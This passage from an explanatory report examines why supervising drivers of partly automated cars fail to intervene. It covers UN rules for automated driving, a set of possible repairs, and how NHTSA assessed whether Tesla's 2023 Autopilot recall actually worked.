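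This arrangement reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone because the user's main driving duty starts with a warning. If the system fails silently, the user receives no demand and keeps the immunity. However, the Act leaves a driver supervising a Level 2 car legally responsible for the driving. It does restrict marketing that could make people think such a car drives itself, which may reduce overconfidence but cannot give drivers more time to react. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027.

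International rules make a similar division. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems and normally gives the user at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop on its own. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's engagement but leaves the driver responsible.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They will become UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Cars must also store safety-relevant data, which could provide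 much of the information missing from current crash reports.

The new rules exclude assisted driving, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes, so they do not address the gaps found in supervised cars. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to take effect within about a month, but an official of the UN working party told AFP, whose story The Korea Herald carried, that the date would be January 2027. The United States, Canada and China supported the rules under a separate agreement that does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but described them as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

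### Matching the repair to the gap

A repair should address the reason the person could not intervene. For instance, better driver monitoring would not help an attentive driver who had one second to react.

| What the review found | Repair to consider first | When it will not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time on certain roads or at certain speeds | A narrower operating domain | The same hazard occurs throughout the domain |
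| The system detected the hazard early but gave no warning | An earlier warning | Detection itself comes too late |
| The person had time but had stopped watching | Monitoring that reacts within seconds | Hazards are visible only briefly |
| The person was watching but misunderstood the system | Training and a clearer display | The failure is too sudden or too rare for people to build the skill |
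| The job requires attention that few people can sustain | A redesigned role | The company cannot control how people do the job |
| Supervisors still fail after other repairs | No supervised mode | The replacement depends on remote staff with the same problem |

**A narrower operating domain** can help even if the driver's behaviour stays the same. In the earlier example, a supervising driver at 64 km/h needed 55 to 72 metres to stop for a lorry that came into view 50 metres ahead. If the feature worked only below 40 km/h on roads with such short views, the same driver would need 29 to 40 metres and could stop before reaching the lorry even with the slowest reaction time. The manufacturer has to enforce the limit in software, because a limit stated only in the manual works only if drivers read and obey it.

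Earlier warnings are useful when the system has information it does not pass on, but more alarms can make things worse. Calvert, Johnsen and George describe ships that use computers to hold their position. The operators called the work "99% boredom and 1% panic" because when something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and it was hard to see what had happened. A repair that adds an alarm should therefore include a test of whether people notice it and choose the right response.

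**Training** is among the main proposals in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), a Delft paper based on a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government. The participants wanted more practice in simulators and regular driver assessments that could change as software updates change the car. This would help owners learn to handle failures, but the workshop gathered opinions and ran no trials, and nobody has shown that a yearly simulator session would prevent crashes. Training is also a poor remedy for lost vigilance, because a well-trained driver can still get bored.

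People cannot train for a system they do not know about. Calvert, Johnsen and George cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The pilots did not know that the aircraft had a new automatic control system and could not counter it when a sensor failed. Calvert, Johnsen and George recommend introducing automation gradually, involving the people who will use it, and reporting all incidents.

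The workshop participants also called for safety certification that covers software updates as well as the original car, and for backup systems that keep the car safe when a person does not respond. Backup systems address a control gap more directly, because a lapse in the driver's attention matters less if the car can slow down and stop safely by itself.

**A redesigned role** changes what the person has to do. Uber could have restored the second operator in its test cars or given operators shorter shifts. In a private car, the manufacturer could keep the driver involved in the steering. In the shared-control experiment at Delft, drivers who steered together with the car reacted faster than when control passed back and forth. Customers may like such a feature less because it relieves them of less of the driving.

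**Removing the supervised mode** is the most drastic repair. A manufacturer could go back to manual driving with automatic emergency braking, or offer automation only where the car needs no supervisor. Either way, no driver has to watch a car that is mostly driving itself. The second option moves the responsibility to designers, managers and remote staff, and the Austin school-bus incident shows that a remote person can also fail. This repair makes most sense when people keep failing in the same way after the manufacturer has tried less drastic changes.

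### Testing a repair: the Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. The recall followed NHTSA investigation EA22-002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the investigation identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Tesla made clear in its recall notice that it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

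On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes the five parts of the repair and the agency's concerns about them. The last column of the table suggests evidence that would show whether each part worked.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Concern or limit | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, so that overriding the steering also switches off cruise control | Drivers who do not realise that the car has stopped steering | Off by default on existing cars; drivers can change it while driving | Fewer override crashes per mile in cars that use it |
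| Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway | Use on unsuitable roads | Drivers can still use Autopilot there | Drivers look up sooner before junctions |
| More monitoring just after Autopilot starts | Drivers who stop paying attention at once | Tesla later changed its sensitivity | Fewer long glances away in the first minutes |
| One-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements | Repeated inattention | Takes effect only after several lapses | Fewer lapses after a suspension |
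| Larger alerts, higher on the screen, in Models 3 and Y | Alerts that drivers miss | Does not make the alert appear sooner | Faster responses to alerts |

The first check is whether cars have the repair and use it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as repaired, or 98.8%. This completion rate is high, but it measures only software installation, so a car counts as repaired even if its owner has never turned on the single-pull option. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many cars had the option active each week.

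The next step is to check whether the repair changes what the car does. NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, before and after the update, and found no difference in when driver warnings began. This result applies only to cars with a covered camera, but it matters because some drivers cover the camera and some older cars do not have one.

A reviewer then needs to know whether drivers behave differently, such as in how long they look away and how soon they respond to an alert. The number of alerts alone is ambiguous. It could rise because the system has become stricter or because drivers have become less attentive, and it could fall because drivers have learned to satisfy the sensor without watching the road. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on people and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. Such a prediction is valuable because the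 company cannot adjust it to fit the results.

Finally, the reviewer compares crashes of cars with and without the repair. NHTSA had found 20 crashes of cars with the repair, in the same three groups it had identified in EA22-002: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. These crashes show that the repair did not eliminate the problem. To determine whether the repair reduced it, NHTSA needed the number of miles driven with Autopilot on, with and without the repair, and it requested those figures by week.

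Suppose the repaired cars had 20 crashes over a distance in which the old crash rate would have produced 30, a reduction of a third. Crash counts vary by chance. A count of 20 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 12 to 31, so the repair might have cut crashes by more than half or made no difference. If the cars had 200 crashes where the old rate would have produced 300, the evidence for a reduction would be strong.

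Even a clear fall in the crash rate might have another cause. Tesla also released updates outside the recall that dealt with skidding on wet roads and with high-speed collisions in turning lanes. If crashes involving loss of grip fell but frontal collisions did not, the skidding update would be a more likely explanation than better supervision. Drivers who found the new alerts annoying might also have switched to Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA's request excluded. Autopilot would then have fewer crashes only because some inattentive drivers had stopped using it, so a fair test would track those drivers' crashes in either feature as well as Autopilot's crash rate.

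Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, thought the repair was inadequate and said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with. The optional setting and the tests with a covered camera support his criticism of those parts of the repair, but they do not show that the whole recall failed. The outcome of NHTSA's inquiry is unconfirmed.

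Even a closed inquiry needs careful reading. In April 2026 NHTSA ended a separate investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely in car parks. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reported that the agency cited software fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents but said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. To judge whether a repair closed a control gap, a reviewer should look for the mileage, driver behaviour and crash data behind the decision. If the agency has not published them, the repair should be recorded as "installed, effect unknown".
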